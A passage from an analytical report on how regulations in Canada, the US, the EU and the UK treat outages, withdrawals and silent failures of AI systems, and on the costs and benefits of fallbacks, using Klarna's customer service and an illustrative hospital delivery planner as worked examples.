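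The continuity requirement may have survived in the current directive, judging by the numbering. In the 2023 version, it was one of three items between the requirements for gender-based analysis and legal advice, and the draft kept only two. The item numbers cited in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide dated October 2025, leave room for three again, but the added item could be a different requirement.

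If the deletion did go through, departments still have to follow the general security policy. But they might treat a failed decision system like any other failed computer, and a plan to restore the computer within a day won't help if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

Under the directive, systems also get stricter treatment based on their effect on people rather than on how much a department depends on them. Officials answer 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, mostly about data, the algorithm and the decision's impact. A system that only sorts incoming applications might score low even if the department no longer had the staff to sort them by hand.

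Officials can also take 15 per cent off the score if they earn at least 80 per cent of the points available for safeguards. A system with 90 risk points would then fall from 53 per cent of the maximum to 45 per cent, which moves it from the second-highest impact level to the one below. The safeguards mainly concern consultation, data quality, fairness and privacy, so a department could get the reduction without having a fallback.

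Little is known about how well departments comply. They have to publish their assessments, but these describe plans without showing whether they work. One aim of the 2024 proposals was to "increase and verify" compliance through reports signed by a senior official, which suggests that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wasn't satisfied with its existing checks.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds most US federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing and monitoring these systems, train their operators and arrange human oversight. Where practicable, the systems must also have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements.

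An agency can stop using an AI system only if it can work without it. However, its chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations. This creates a poor incentive, because the more an agency depends on its AI, the more easily it can justify a waiver. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office, but the number of waivers wouldn't show how many of the systems without waivers have a working fallback.

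A fail-safe that only stops the AI may prevent harm without keeping the mission going. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, so it didn't cover the military's classified use of Claude. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to protect themselves against being locked in to one supplier, for example by making sure they can take their data elsewhere.

Some of the most direct official advice on dependence is voluntary. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as pumping at a waterworks. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.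 They recommend fail-safes that let AI fail without disrupting critical operations, and say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings.

This advice covers the technology and the people who have to take over from it. But operators don't have to follow it or report whether they do, so its effect is hard to judge.

### Exit plans and concentration

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has imposed stricter duties on banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers digital services that a firm uses on an ongoing basis, which would normally include access to a supplier's AI model, though it has no special rules for AI.

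If such a service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs an *exit strategy*, a documented and tested plan for moving the work to another supplier or doing it in-house without disrupting its business. The plan must allow for the supplier's failure, a decline in service quality and the end of the contract. Firms must also test their continuity plans for these functions at least once a year.

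DORA requires a firm to assess concentration before it signs a contract. The firm has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it already relies on the same supplier or closely connected ones for other important work. A bank that buys a chatbot from one company and a fraud detector from another might discover that both run on the same model. It then has to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but DORA doesn't require it to choose a second supplier.

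The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves off it. This works for an ordinary commercial dispute, but not for a government order like the one in June 2026, which a supplier must obey at once whatever its contracts require. A bank whose exit plan assumes six months of cooperation therefore also needs a fallback it can use on the day such an order takes effect.

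Whether a firm must have an exit strategy also depends on how it classifies the function. A bank that starts using an AI system as a minor trial may not need an exit strategy. Staff may then come to rely on the system without anyone revising the classification, as happened with the hospital service's planner.

The available evidence on compliance is mostly about record-keeping. Firms must keep a register of their digital suppliers, and the EU's financial supervisors held a voluntary trial of these registers in 2024. Of nearly 1,000 registers, only 6.5 per cent passed all 116 data quality checks, but half of the rest failed fewer than five, so most firms were probably close to an acceptable register before the law applied. Even a complete register doesn't show whether a firm could leave any of its suppliers.

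Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that the whole financial sector depends on. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It included no specialist AI developers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though the big cloud companies also sell access to AI models. The supervisors can inspect the listed companies and make recommendations to them.

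Britain has a similar regime for *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Its rules, which took effect on 1 January 2025, require a designated supplier to map its dependencies, test how it would cope with severe disruption, report major incidents and prepare for the end of its services. The rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated. It had designated none by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

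### Impact tolerances

UK financial regulators also require limits on how long a service can be interrupted, and leave firms to decide how to stay within them. A bank identifies its important business services, such as letting customers make payments. For each one it sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption customers or the financial system could tolerate. The tolerance must include a length of time. The bank then maps the people, technology and suppliers each service depends on, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible circumstances.

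These rules bind banks, insurers, payment companies and the larger investment firms, among others. They took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances.

The hospital service could use the same method. Suppose it decided that urgent deliveries would be late if it went more than an hour without a usable plan (an illustrative figure). Its dispatcher needs 45 minutes to collect the map and plan the urgent routes, so this fallback would meet the one-hour tolerance if someone noticed the outage within 15 minutes. A second planner or a plan made the evening before could also meet it. The tolerance would be the same whether the planner had crashed or its supplier had withdrawn it.

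An organisation can satisfy a rule that demands a fallback with a document nobody has tried. This approach avoids that weakness, and the impact tolerance gives the test a clear pass mark. However, each firm proposes its own tolerance and can make the test easier by choosing a generous one, although regulators can challenge the choice. The tolerance also normally applies to a single disruption, so a service could fail briefly every week without exceeding it.

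It is hard to tell from public information how many firms comply, because they don't have to publish their self-assessments. The Treasury Committee found that nine large banks and building societies had at least 803 hours of unplanned outages between January 2023 and February 2025, before the final deadline. Long interruptions were therefore happening while the firms were running their tests, though the total doesn't show whether any single outage exceeded a tolerance.

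### The Cabinet Office's question

A government may want to know what would happen if the whole country lost access to the best AI models. After the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, asked the business department for an urgent assessment. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report from August, describes the assessment as having an economic part and a security part. Officials would estimate what it costs British companies to go without a new model for even a few weeks while foreign competitors use it. They would also examine whether foreign users of advanced models could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone had fixed them.

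The officials expected to finish within weeks, but no estimate seems to have become public by early December.

The economic part, as described, is mostly about the cost of getting a new model late rather than the cost of losing one that existing work depends on. For the hospital service, losing its present planner after the experienced dispatchers had retired would be much more serious than waiting a month for a slightly faster one. Even a precise estimate of the cost of delay could therefore greatly understate the country's dependence. To estimate the cost of a loss, officials would need to know which essential services use which models and how long each could manage without them. Many organisations don't have this information about themselves.

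The security part already has a practical example. According to a Reuters report cited by the law firm CMS, many large British banks were still waiting in the summer for Anthropic's model Mythos, which some American institutions already had. The British banks were concerned that others would have a better tool than they did, though they had lost nothing they were using.

A House of Commons committee also warned on 7 July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments list the loss of advanced AI on their national risk registers and negotiate guarantees of access with one another. A guarantee between governments might have more force than a commercial contract, since a government ordered the June withdrawal.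 But a government could break its guarantee, and neither proposal would give a hospital another way to plan its deliveries.

### How the rules treat each kind of failure

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Outage | Withdrawal | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | Backup is one permitted solution | Not covered | Accuracy and robustness, but no independent check |
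| Canada's continuity requirement | Unclear | Recovery and continuity plans | Covered if the plan works without the model | Not covered, though other parts of the directive require monitoring |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Fail-safe where practicable | Little | Testing, monitoring and human oversight |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Voluntary | Fail-safes and manual skills | Manual skills may help | Monitoring and human oversight |
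| DORA | Yes | Continuity plans, tested yearly | Exit strategy | Exit strategy helps once someone notices |
| UK impact tolerances | Yes | Time limit | Same time limit | Partly, through tests with corrupted data |

Outages get the most attention, probably because regulators developed many of these rules from older ones about computer failures. The financial rules also cover withdrawal fairly well, though DORA's exit plans suit a gradual departure better than a sudden one.

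Silent failures are the largest gap. A continuity plan starts when somebody declares the system unavailable, and an impact tolerance is easiest to apply when there is a visible interruption to time. Suppose the hospital service's planner leaves out a hospital, the vans depart at 7 a.m., and that hospital calls at noon. By then the service has gone five hours without a usable plan, far beyond its one-hour tolerance, although the planner was never down. A rule requiring only a fallback would not prevent this.

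The UK rules come closest to dealing with this through continuity testing, because the scenarios firms should consider include the corruption of important data. Testing for corrupted data would catch a planner working from an altered list of hospitals, but it might miss one that had the right list and still produced a bad plan.

Other rules rely on people to notice wrong output. Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision in higher-impact cases. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. But being aware of the bias doesn't give a dispatcher new evidence about the plan. The hospital service could comply with a rule requiring human approval even if its dispatcher missed nearly every bad plan.

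A more promising measure in the 2024 draft of Canada's directive would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every time a person overrode the system, then use these records to find and correct faults. This would help with recurring errors, but only after someone had noticed or been harmed by the first few.

Regulators could extend impact tolerances to silent failures by measuring the time from when the output first goes wrong. A firm would then have to estimate how long an error could go unnoticed. It could test the estimate by planting errors and timing how long staff took to find them. The hospital service would fail this test if it relied on complaints from hospitals, but it might pass if a clerk compared every plan with the hospitals' orders before the vans left.

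## What does lower dependence cost?

An organisation that prepares to lose its AI system pays for the preparation every year, even if the AI works perfectly. It pays engineers to build and test a second way of doing the work, and it pays for people, contracts and skills that it seldom uses. The protective measures can also cause failures themselves, which adds days when the work doesn't get done.

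| Protection | Engineering cost | Organisational cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | Keeping maps, lists and printed routes up to date | Spare dispatchers, training and practice days |
| Second AI supplier | Connecting it and testing it after every update | A duplicate contract, reserved capacity and security approvals |
| Independent check | Building the comparisons and dealing with false alarms | A clerk's time and less time to load the vans |
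| Smaller role for the AI | Slower or poorer plans every day | Staff for work the AI could do |
| Larger stocks at hospitals | More refrigerators | Blood that expires before anyone needs it |

Few organisations publish what these measures cost them. The best public figures are the savings companies report from replacing people with AI. A company that keeps some of those people in reserve gives up part of those savings.

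### Building, testing and poorer output

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes a warning from Norman Fuqua's textbook on electronic design that redundancy adds complexity, weight, space and power consumption. For software, the main problem is complexity. If the hospital service adds a second planner, it has to connect that planner to the hospitals' orders, the list of closed roads and the drivers' app, and each connection can fail.

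The amount of testing grows faster than the number of planners. Suppose each supplier updates its model four times a year. With one planner, the service runs four rounds of tests. With two planners, there are eight updates, and each requires one round to test the new version and another to compare its errors with the other planner's, for a total of 16. With three planners, the total would be 36. A manual fallback, such as a dispatcher with a map, avoids this extra testing because model updates don't affect it.

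Checks and simpler methods also make the work slower or worse. A check that takes a clerk ten minutes a day uses about 61 hours a year. Perseverance covered about a third of its usual daily distance when people planned its drives without AutoNav. How much this matters depends on how often the organisation uses the simpler method. If dispatchers' routes are 10 per cent longer than the planner's, a service that plans by hand only during outages drives the extra distance on about four days a year, while one that always plans its urgent routes by hand drives it every day.

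Adding a spare may not be the best use of the money. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a design safe. They prefer to remove a hazard, simplify the system or make its parts depend less on each other. For example, workers can't connect the wrong wires if the plugs fit only the right sockets. Setting vans aside for urgent deliveries is a similar measure. But this advice is about preventing accidents, and even in a simplified system someone still has to plan the urgent routes when the AI stops.

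### Technical debt

*Technical debt* is the future work a team creates by choosing a quick or untidy solution now. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 types of debt in AI systems. It groups them by cause into seven classes, such as data, design, documentation and testing, and links them to six safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. Much of this debt stays hidden until performance drops or the system fails. Changing data and continuous learning then make the cause hard to trace.

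One of the review's 34 guidelines recommends a way to switch control between the AI and a person. A fallback can therefore reduce the risk from technical debt, but it can also add debt. Suppose a programmer at the hospital service writes a small program that converts the second planner's routes for the drivers' app, and leaves no notes. Six months later, the first supplier adds a label for boxes that must stay cold, and the programmer updates only the main connection. The second planner still produces good routes, but drivers using them would not see which boxes to refrigerate.

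Nobody would notice a fault in the second planner until the service needed it. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists this among the disadvantages of redundancy, because a fault in one parallel component is hard to detect while the whole system keeps working. If such a fault appears once every two years on average, and the service finds it only by testing, a fallback tested once a year will be broken about 21 per cent of the time, and one tested monthly about 2 per cent. If the manual fallback's maps and lists went wrong that often, it could not reach its illustrative success rate of 90 per cent with yearly tests.

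Tukur and colleagues sort debts by cause and risk, not by cost, so their list can help an organisation find its debts but not budget for them.

### Staff, contracts and forgone savings

The hospital service would need a third more planning capacity to get through a long withdrawal of the AI without postponing deliveries. The AI makes that extra capacity unnecessary for most of the year. NATS estimated that a large manual reserve would require about 200 more staff. An organisation can reduce the cost of reserve staff by giving them other work, but that work stops in an emergency.

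Waiting until after a scare to hire the reserve may be a false economy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US nuclear regulator ordered more security at power plants. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) cites interviews suggesting that some plants made their existing guards work longer hours, and that pressure to hire quickly led to weaker background checks and less training. A hospital service that had to find ten dispatchers within a month would face similar pressures.

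A second supplier costs money even if the organisation never switches to it. The organisation has to negotiate another contract, repeat the security review and perhaps pay for capacity it doesn't use. If it splits its work between two suppliers to keep both connections in use, it may also lose a bulk discount.

The largest cost may be the salaries an organisation could have stopped paying. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has published figures for such savings.

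### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, or two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna (2024) said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents and expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. The company also said that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, that their problems were solved in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent.

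Klarna had meanwhile stopped hiring. According to Banking Dive (2025), its full-time workforce shrank from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024. These figures don't measure how many customer service agents the AI replaced, because Klarna also used a few thousand agents from outside firms.

In February 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do every job that people do (Fortune, 2025). By May he had changed his mind about customer service. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

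Klarna's return to human agents was smaller than this suggests. Newswav's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* reports that only two people had started in the new pilot. Klarna wanted the pilot's remote workers to eventually replace its outsourced agents, not to take work back from the AI. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance agents.

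In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). But Klarna's total spending on customer service and operations was rising again. The 2024 figures below come from *Klarna's AI Savings* (Wayt, 2024), and the others come from Klarna (2025) and Klarna's first-quarter (2026) and second-quarter (2026) results.

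| Period | Customer service and operations | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2024 | $140 million | About $163 million | −14% |
| July to September 2025 | $53 million | $44 million | +20% |
| January to March 2026 | $55 million | $51 million | +8% |
| April to June 2026 | $58 million | $51 million | +14% |

These costs could have risen even if the saving was real, because Klarna was growing. Its revenue rose by 28 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, so the costs fell slightly as a share of revenue, from about 6.2 to 5.9 per cent. Klarna also calculated that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction in early 2025, down from $0.32 two years before, according to another article in Customer Experience Dive (2025). The $60 million is presumably what Klarna would have paid more agents to do the same work. Outsiders can't check that estimate against Klarna's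 accounts, which combine customer service with other operations.

If the $60 million is a yearly figure, one agent's work costs about $70,000 a year. Keeping 100 such agents in reserve, as one kind of fallback, would then cost Klarna roughly $7 million a year.

Klarna's figures don't include the cost of the lower quality that Siemiatkowski acknowledged. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off people with valuable knowledge of the company. Klarna maintained that satisfaction had not fallen. Both claims could be true if the AI answered simple questions better and difficult ones worse. For example, if satisfaction rose from 80 to 85 per cent for the easier two thirds of chats and fell from 80 to 70 per cent for the rest, the average would still be 80 per cent. The number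 of active customers grew by 32 per cent in the year to September 2025, so poor service can't have driven many away.

The figures also don't show what would happen if the assistant stopped. If it still handled two thirds of chats, the human agents would face three times as many, though the extra ones would mostly be short and simple. If "a few thousand" human agents means 3,000, taking on the work of 853 more would add only about 28 per cent to their workload. Klarna could probably get through an outage with long queues. It changed course because its managers were unhappy with a working AI, so the case is better evidence of what it costs to keep people than of the damage from losing an AI system.

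### Visible savings and invisible losses

Savings from AI appear in the next quarter's accounts, but nobody records the disasters that a fallback prevented. Leggett wondered whether Klarna cut costs partly to look good before it went public in September 2025. That is speculation, but any manager who has to show results soon has a similar incentive.

Suppose an AI system has one serious failure every ten years on average, and a manager who stays for three years removes the fallback to save money. The manager has about a 73 per cent chance of leaving before any serious failure happens, with a record of savings and no losses, even if the eventual failure costs far more than keeping the fallback would have.

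The incentive is weaker when failures are frequent. The hospital service's planner has four outages a year, so a manager who abolished the manual fallback would probably see extra failed days within months. A manager is more likely to neglect preparations for a long withdrawal, which the organisation may never have experienced. The organisation could reward managers for passing tests of the fallback as well as for savings, because a test produces a result even in a year without failures.

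### When protection causes failures

In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature, according to Dulac and colleagues.

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) described three ways redundancy can backfire in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. He was writing about proposals to protect nuclear sites by adding guards, but drew some of his examples from engineering.

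**Common-cause failure.** An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them all. Sagan assumed for illustration that 40 per cent of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If the aircraft has *n* engines, can fly on any one of them, and each fails with probability *p*, then

*chance of losing the aircraft = 1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ + (0.6p)ⁿ*

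The terms before the plus sign give the chance that at least one engine fails destructively, and the last term gives the chance that all of them simply stop. If *p* were 10 per cent, far worse than for any real engine, an aircraft with one engine would crash on 10 per cent of flights. A second engine would reduce the crash rate to 8.2 per cent, but a third would raise it to 11.5 per cent. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis when it decided that two engines would make its 777 safer than three or more.

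In the beta-factor model, a third planner hardly helped but did no harm. Under Sagan's assumption, however, each new component adds another way to disable the rest. For example, if a second planner at the hospital service had permission to edit the shared list of requests, a fault in that planner could corrupt the list for the first planner and the dispatcher too. The service can prevent this by letting both planners read the list but not change it.

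**Shirking.** People may take less care when they know that others are checking the same thing. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because workers had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that nobody found the mistake partly because so many people were looking, but nobody has shown that a smaller group would have found it.

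Sagan's numerical example starts with one guard who is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied that the 15-point drop is an assumption that no public data support. The results are very different if each added guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard is effective under each assumption.

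| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Each loses 15 per cent (Bunn) | Each loses 5 per cent (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three cases. Bunn adds that guards may become more effective in a larger group, because they are less likely to run away from a fight they think they can win. He recommends measuring the effect in mock attacks instead of assuming it. The hospital service could make shirking less likely by giving each checker a different job. If the clerk compares the urgent stops with the hospitals' orders and the dispatcher checks the loads, neither can assume the other has done both checks.

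**Overcompensation.** A safeguard may encourage people to take more risks. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, four senior managers at the company that made its rocket boosters at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal behind the first. The cold stiffened both seals, and both failed.

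Many people instead blame the decision on pressure to launch on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's own procedures had gradually led it to accept dangerous conditions as normal. Sagan thought neither cause explained why the managers didn't ask for more time, but trust in the second seal could easily have combined with both.

If the delivery service advertised its new fallback, hospitals might cut their blood stocks further, and by more than the fallback justifies. The service could ask them to agree on a minimum stock before it introduces the fallback.

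Several researchers have replied that engineers can deal with such problems in the design. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) objected that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Yellman distinguished failures that spread from one component to another from failures with a common outside cause. The distinction matters in practice because a barrier between two engines may stop a fire from spreading, but won't protect either engine from contaminated fuel. Yellman's earlier paper, *Redundancy Killers*, presents methods for assessing how much related failures reduce safety, so that engineers can limit or remove their effects.

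Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's argument in a computer simulation of a guard force. Adding guards improved security at first, but then worsened it because terrorists could infiltrate a larger force more easily. Shirking reduced security further. Overcompensation alone did not make adding guards counterproductive, but it left the system less able to tolerate the other problems. The simulation is built on Sagan's own hypotheses, so it can't confirm them. It also assumes that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, which suggests expanding supervision as guards are added.

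These replies show that backfiring is avoidable, but avoiding it takes more analysis, supervision and testing. Norman adds that dedicated workers get round safeguards that stop them from doing their jobs, a problem that training won't solve. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. If the hospital service's check regularly keeps the vans in the depot after 7 a.m., a conscientious dispatcher may start sending them out before the clerk has finished.

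### The price of practice

Even a well-designed manual fallback needs practice because skills fade, but practising on real deliveries can cause failures. Suppose the hospital service switches its planner off and plans by hand one day a month. Each manual day adds a 5 per cent chance of missing an urgent delivery. This is half the 10 per cent chance that the fallback fails in a real outage, because staff can choose a quiet day in advance. The figures are illustrative.

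*failed days from practice = 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 a year*

The manual fallback cuts the number of failed days caused by outages from 3.2 to 0.4 a year, a reduction of 2.8. Practice adds back 0.6 days, leaving a net reduction of 2.2. Including practice raises the service's total with the fallback from 3.4 to 4.0 failed days a year, or from 1.0 to 1.6 if it also has the independent check.

However, dispatchers who never practised would still manage some outages, so not all of the 2.8 days depend on practice. Suppose that without practice, the chance that an outage causes a failed day rose from 10 to 25 per cent. Outages would then cause 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 failed day a year instead of 0.4, so practice would prevent 0.6 failed days a year, as many as it causes. Practice would be worthwhile for outages alone only if skills faded further than that. Otherwise, the service would have to justify it by the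 need to prepare for a withdrawal or to replace plans that fail the check.

More practice soon stops helping with outages. Twenty-four manual days a year would cause another 0.6 failed days, but outages cause only 0.4 once the fallback is in place, so the added practice would cause more failed days than it prevented even if it made dispatchers perfect.

A manager could also improve the service's results for a while by cancelling practice. The total would fall from 4.0 to about 3.4 in the first year, while the dispatchers still remembered their skills. The extra failures would come later and look like bad luck with outages.

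The service can make practice safer by letting the planner run in the background. Dispatchers plan by hand as usual, and a clerk gives the drivers the AI's plan only if the manual one is late or leaves out an urgent request. If this prevents four out of five of the failures that practice would have caused, twelve manual days a year cause 0.12 failed days. The dispatchers shouldn't see the AI's plan until they have finished their own, or they will get less practice. But with the planner still running, the service wouldn't discover if a list of requests existed only on the planner's screen. To find such problems, it could switch the planner off completely on two of the twelve days, which would raise the total to about 0.2 failed days a year.

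## When is lower dependence worth its cost?

An organisation should add a protection if the failures it prevents would cost more than the protection does:

*failed days avoided a year × cost of one failed day > yearly cost of the protection*

Suppose a failed day costs the hospital service $200,000, mostly for emergency couriers and cancelled operations. The manual fallback costs $400,000 a year and the independent check costs $600,000. These figures, like all the others for the service, are illustrative. The fallback avoids 2.8 failed days a year, but practising it causes 0.6. The check, which the service would add after the fallback, avoids another 2.4.

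| Protection | Failed days avoided a year | Saving at $200,000 a failed day | Yearly cost | Pays if a failed day costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | 2.8 − 0.6 = 2.2 | $440,000 | $400,000 | $182,000 |
| Independent check | 2.4 | $480,000 | $600,000 | $250,000 |

The fallback's benefits exceed its cost by only $40,000 a year, while the check loses $120,000 a year. But the calculation leaves out long withdrawals. Suppose improvising a fallback during one would lead to 20 more failed days than having one ready, at a cost of $4 million. Even a 2 per cent annual chance of such a withdrawal would add $80,000 a year to the fallback's value.

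The service should judge each protection by what it adds to the others. At $220,000 a failed day, the check alone would still lose $72,000 a year, even though the fallback and the check together look worth buying because they would save about $1.01 million for $1 million. A cheaper check that compared only the urgent stops with the hospitals' orders might do better. If it cost $100,000 and avoided 0.8 failed days, it would save $160,000.

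The same rule applies to buying a better AI system. With the fallback in place, a planner that failed half as often would avoid 1.7 failed days, worth $340,000. The check would then avoid only 1.2 failed days, and would not pay for itself unless a failed day cost at least $500,000. *Optimum number of single points of failure*, an essay on system design, argues that a budget is divided correctly when moving a dollar from one protection to another no longer reduces the expected damage, and concludes that the best number of single points of failure is rarely zero. Spending millions to prevent a crash may be justified for an air traffic control system, but not for a flight simulator game, where a crash wastes one player's afternoon.

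The answer also depends on whose losses the service counts. If its contract sets a penalty of $50,000 for a failed day and the hospitals bear the other $150,000, the fallback saves the service only $110,000 a year. Unless the hospitals raised the penalty or shared the cost, the service would then refuse to buy the fallback, even though it is worthwhile for everyone together.

The cost of a protection can depend on the accounting method. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) examines an AI system that advises nurses in three American emergency departments. Revenue rose by $15.4 million over 180 days. The extra margin was $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same average amount. The hospital service faces a similar choice in how it counts the cost of its reserve dispatchers. If they already work there and have time to spare,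 the fallback may cost much less than their share of the payroll.

### Rare disasters

Suppose one failed day in 100 costs $10 million, because it coincides with a major accident and patients die. The average cost of a failed day is then

*0.99 × $200,000 + 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $298,000*

Both protections are now worth their cost. The fallback saves about $656,000 a year and the check saves about $715,000. A third of the average comes from a kind of day that the service may never have had.

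With the fallback and monthly practice, the service has about four failed days a year. If one failed day in 100 is such a disaster, the service would expect one about every 25 years. The check is worth its cost if at least one failed day in 196 is a disaster, or about one every 49 years, but not if disasters happen only once a century. The service has to decide whether to spend $600,000 a year based on a frequency it can hardly measure. Even at one disaster every 25 years, there is about a two in three chance of seeing none in ten years. To be 95 per cent confident that disasters are too rare to justify the check, the service would need almost 150 years without one.

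Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. RAND's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier research that found that proving a car's safety on the road before release would take decades or longer.

Smaller failures don't show how bad a disaster would be, either. In the San Francisco power cut, a stalled Waymo car delayed one ambulance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. The harm could grow faster than the number of cars, because stalled cars can block one another. Some did in San Francisco, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law.

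The service can at least work backwards by asking hospital doctors whether one failed day in 196 could plausibly be a disaster, which is easier than asking them for an exact probability. It should also consider whether it could survive the loss. An organisation that would go bankrupt from a $10 million loss may sensibly pay more for protection than the average loss would justify, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

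### Six conditions that change the answer

*Severity* makes a failed day worse, but engineers don't consider it alone. The car standard ISO 26262 also has them rate how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. Of the 36 possible combinations, which Lohn reproduces in full, only the worst gets the strictest level, D. Each step down on any of the three scales lowers the level by one. For example, a potentially fatal fault in a common situation gets a D if the driver can hardly control the car and a B if the driver can control it easily.

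*Reversibility* matters because a mistake does less harm if staff can undo it. If the planner postpones a delivery that only tops up a store, a van can bring the supplies the next day, but nobody can undo a death. For reversible mistakes, a quick way to correct them may be a better choice than a way to prevent them.

*Time to react* determines which protections can work. The dispatcher's 45 minutes are short enough for a delivery due at noon but too long for a car about to hit a wall. When there are only seconds to react, the protection has to be automatic and always running, which usually makes it more expensive.

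The *ease of noticing errors* determines whether a fallback is enough. If all ten of the planner's yearly failures were outages, the fallback would avoid 7.0 failed days, or 6.4 after accounting for practice, and save $1.28 million. If all ten were silent, the fallback alone would avoid no failed days. With the check, it would avoid 3.4 after accounting for practice, saving $680,000, which is less than the $1 million the two cost together.

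The $200,000 average assumes that failures happen at random, but an adversary would choose to disable the planner during a major accident. One such attack every ten years, at $10 million each, would cost an average of $1 million a year, as much as both protections cost together. The protections would prevent that loss only if the attacker couldn't disable them too.

The *quality of the alternative* matters because practice with a poor fallback can cause more failures than the fallback prevents. Suppose the dispatchers failed in half of all outages instead of a tenth. The fallback would then avoid only 1.2 failed days a year. If practice days again went wrong half as often as real outages, twelve practice days a year would cause 3.0 failed days. The service would have to let the planner run in the background during practice, or find a better fallback.

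### Tasks with no safe fallback

Some tasks can't acceptably be stopped partway through. Lohn gives the example of a car without a steering wheel. If its AI meets something unfamiliar, it can't hand control to a sleeping passenger and must decide at once whether to swerve. The same is true of a military system that has lost contact with its operators, and perhaps of software that defends computers against attacks too fast for people to follow.

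In these cases, detecting that the AI can't handle a situation doesn't help much, because nothing else is ready to take over. Lohn concludes that engineers have to measure how well the AI performs in unfamiliar conditions and how often it will meet them. This is a good argument for spending more on reliability.

Before the task begins, the organisation can still limit where it uses the AI, for example by keeping driverless cars in dry, sunny places. It can also decide that leaving out the steering wheel isn't worth the saving.

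### When the AI is much better than the fallback

Holding back a good AI system can do more harm than its failures would. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 expected of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities.

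Waymo calculated these figures itself, using crash reports that other researchers can examine. It adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive. But Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city streets mapped in advance. The figures also don't show what happens when hundreds of cars fail together.

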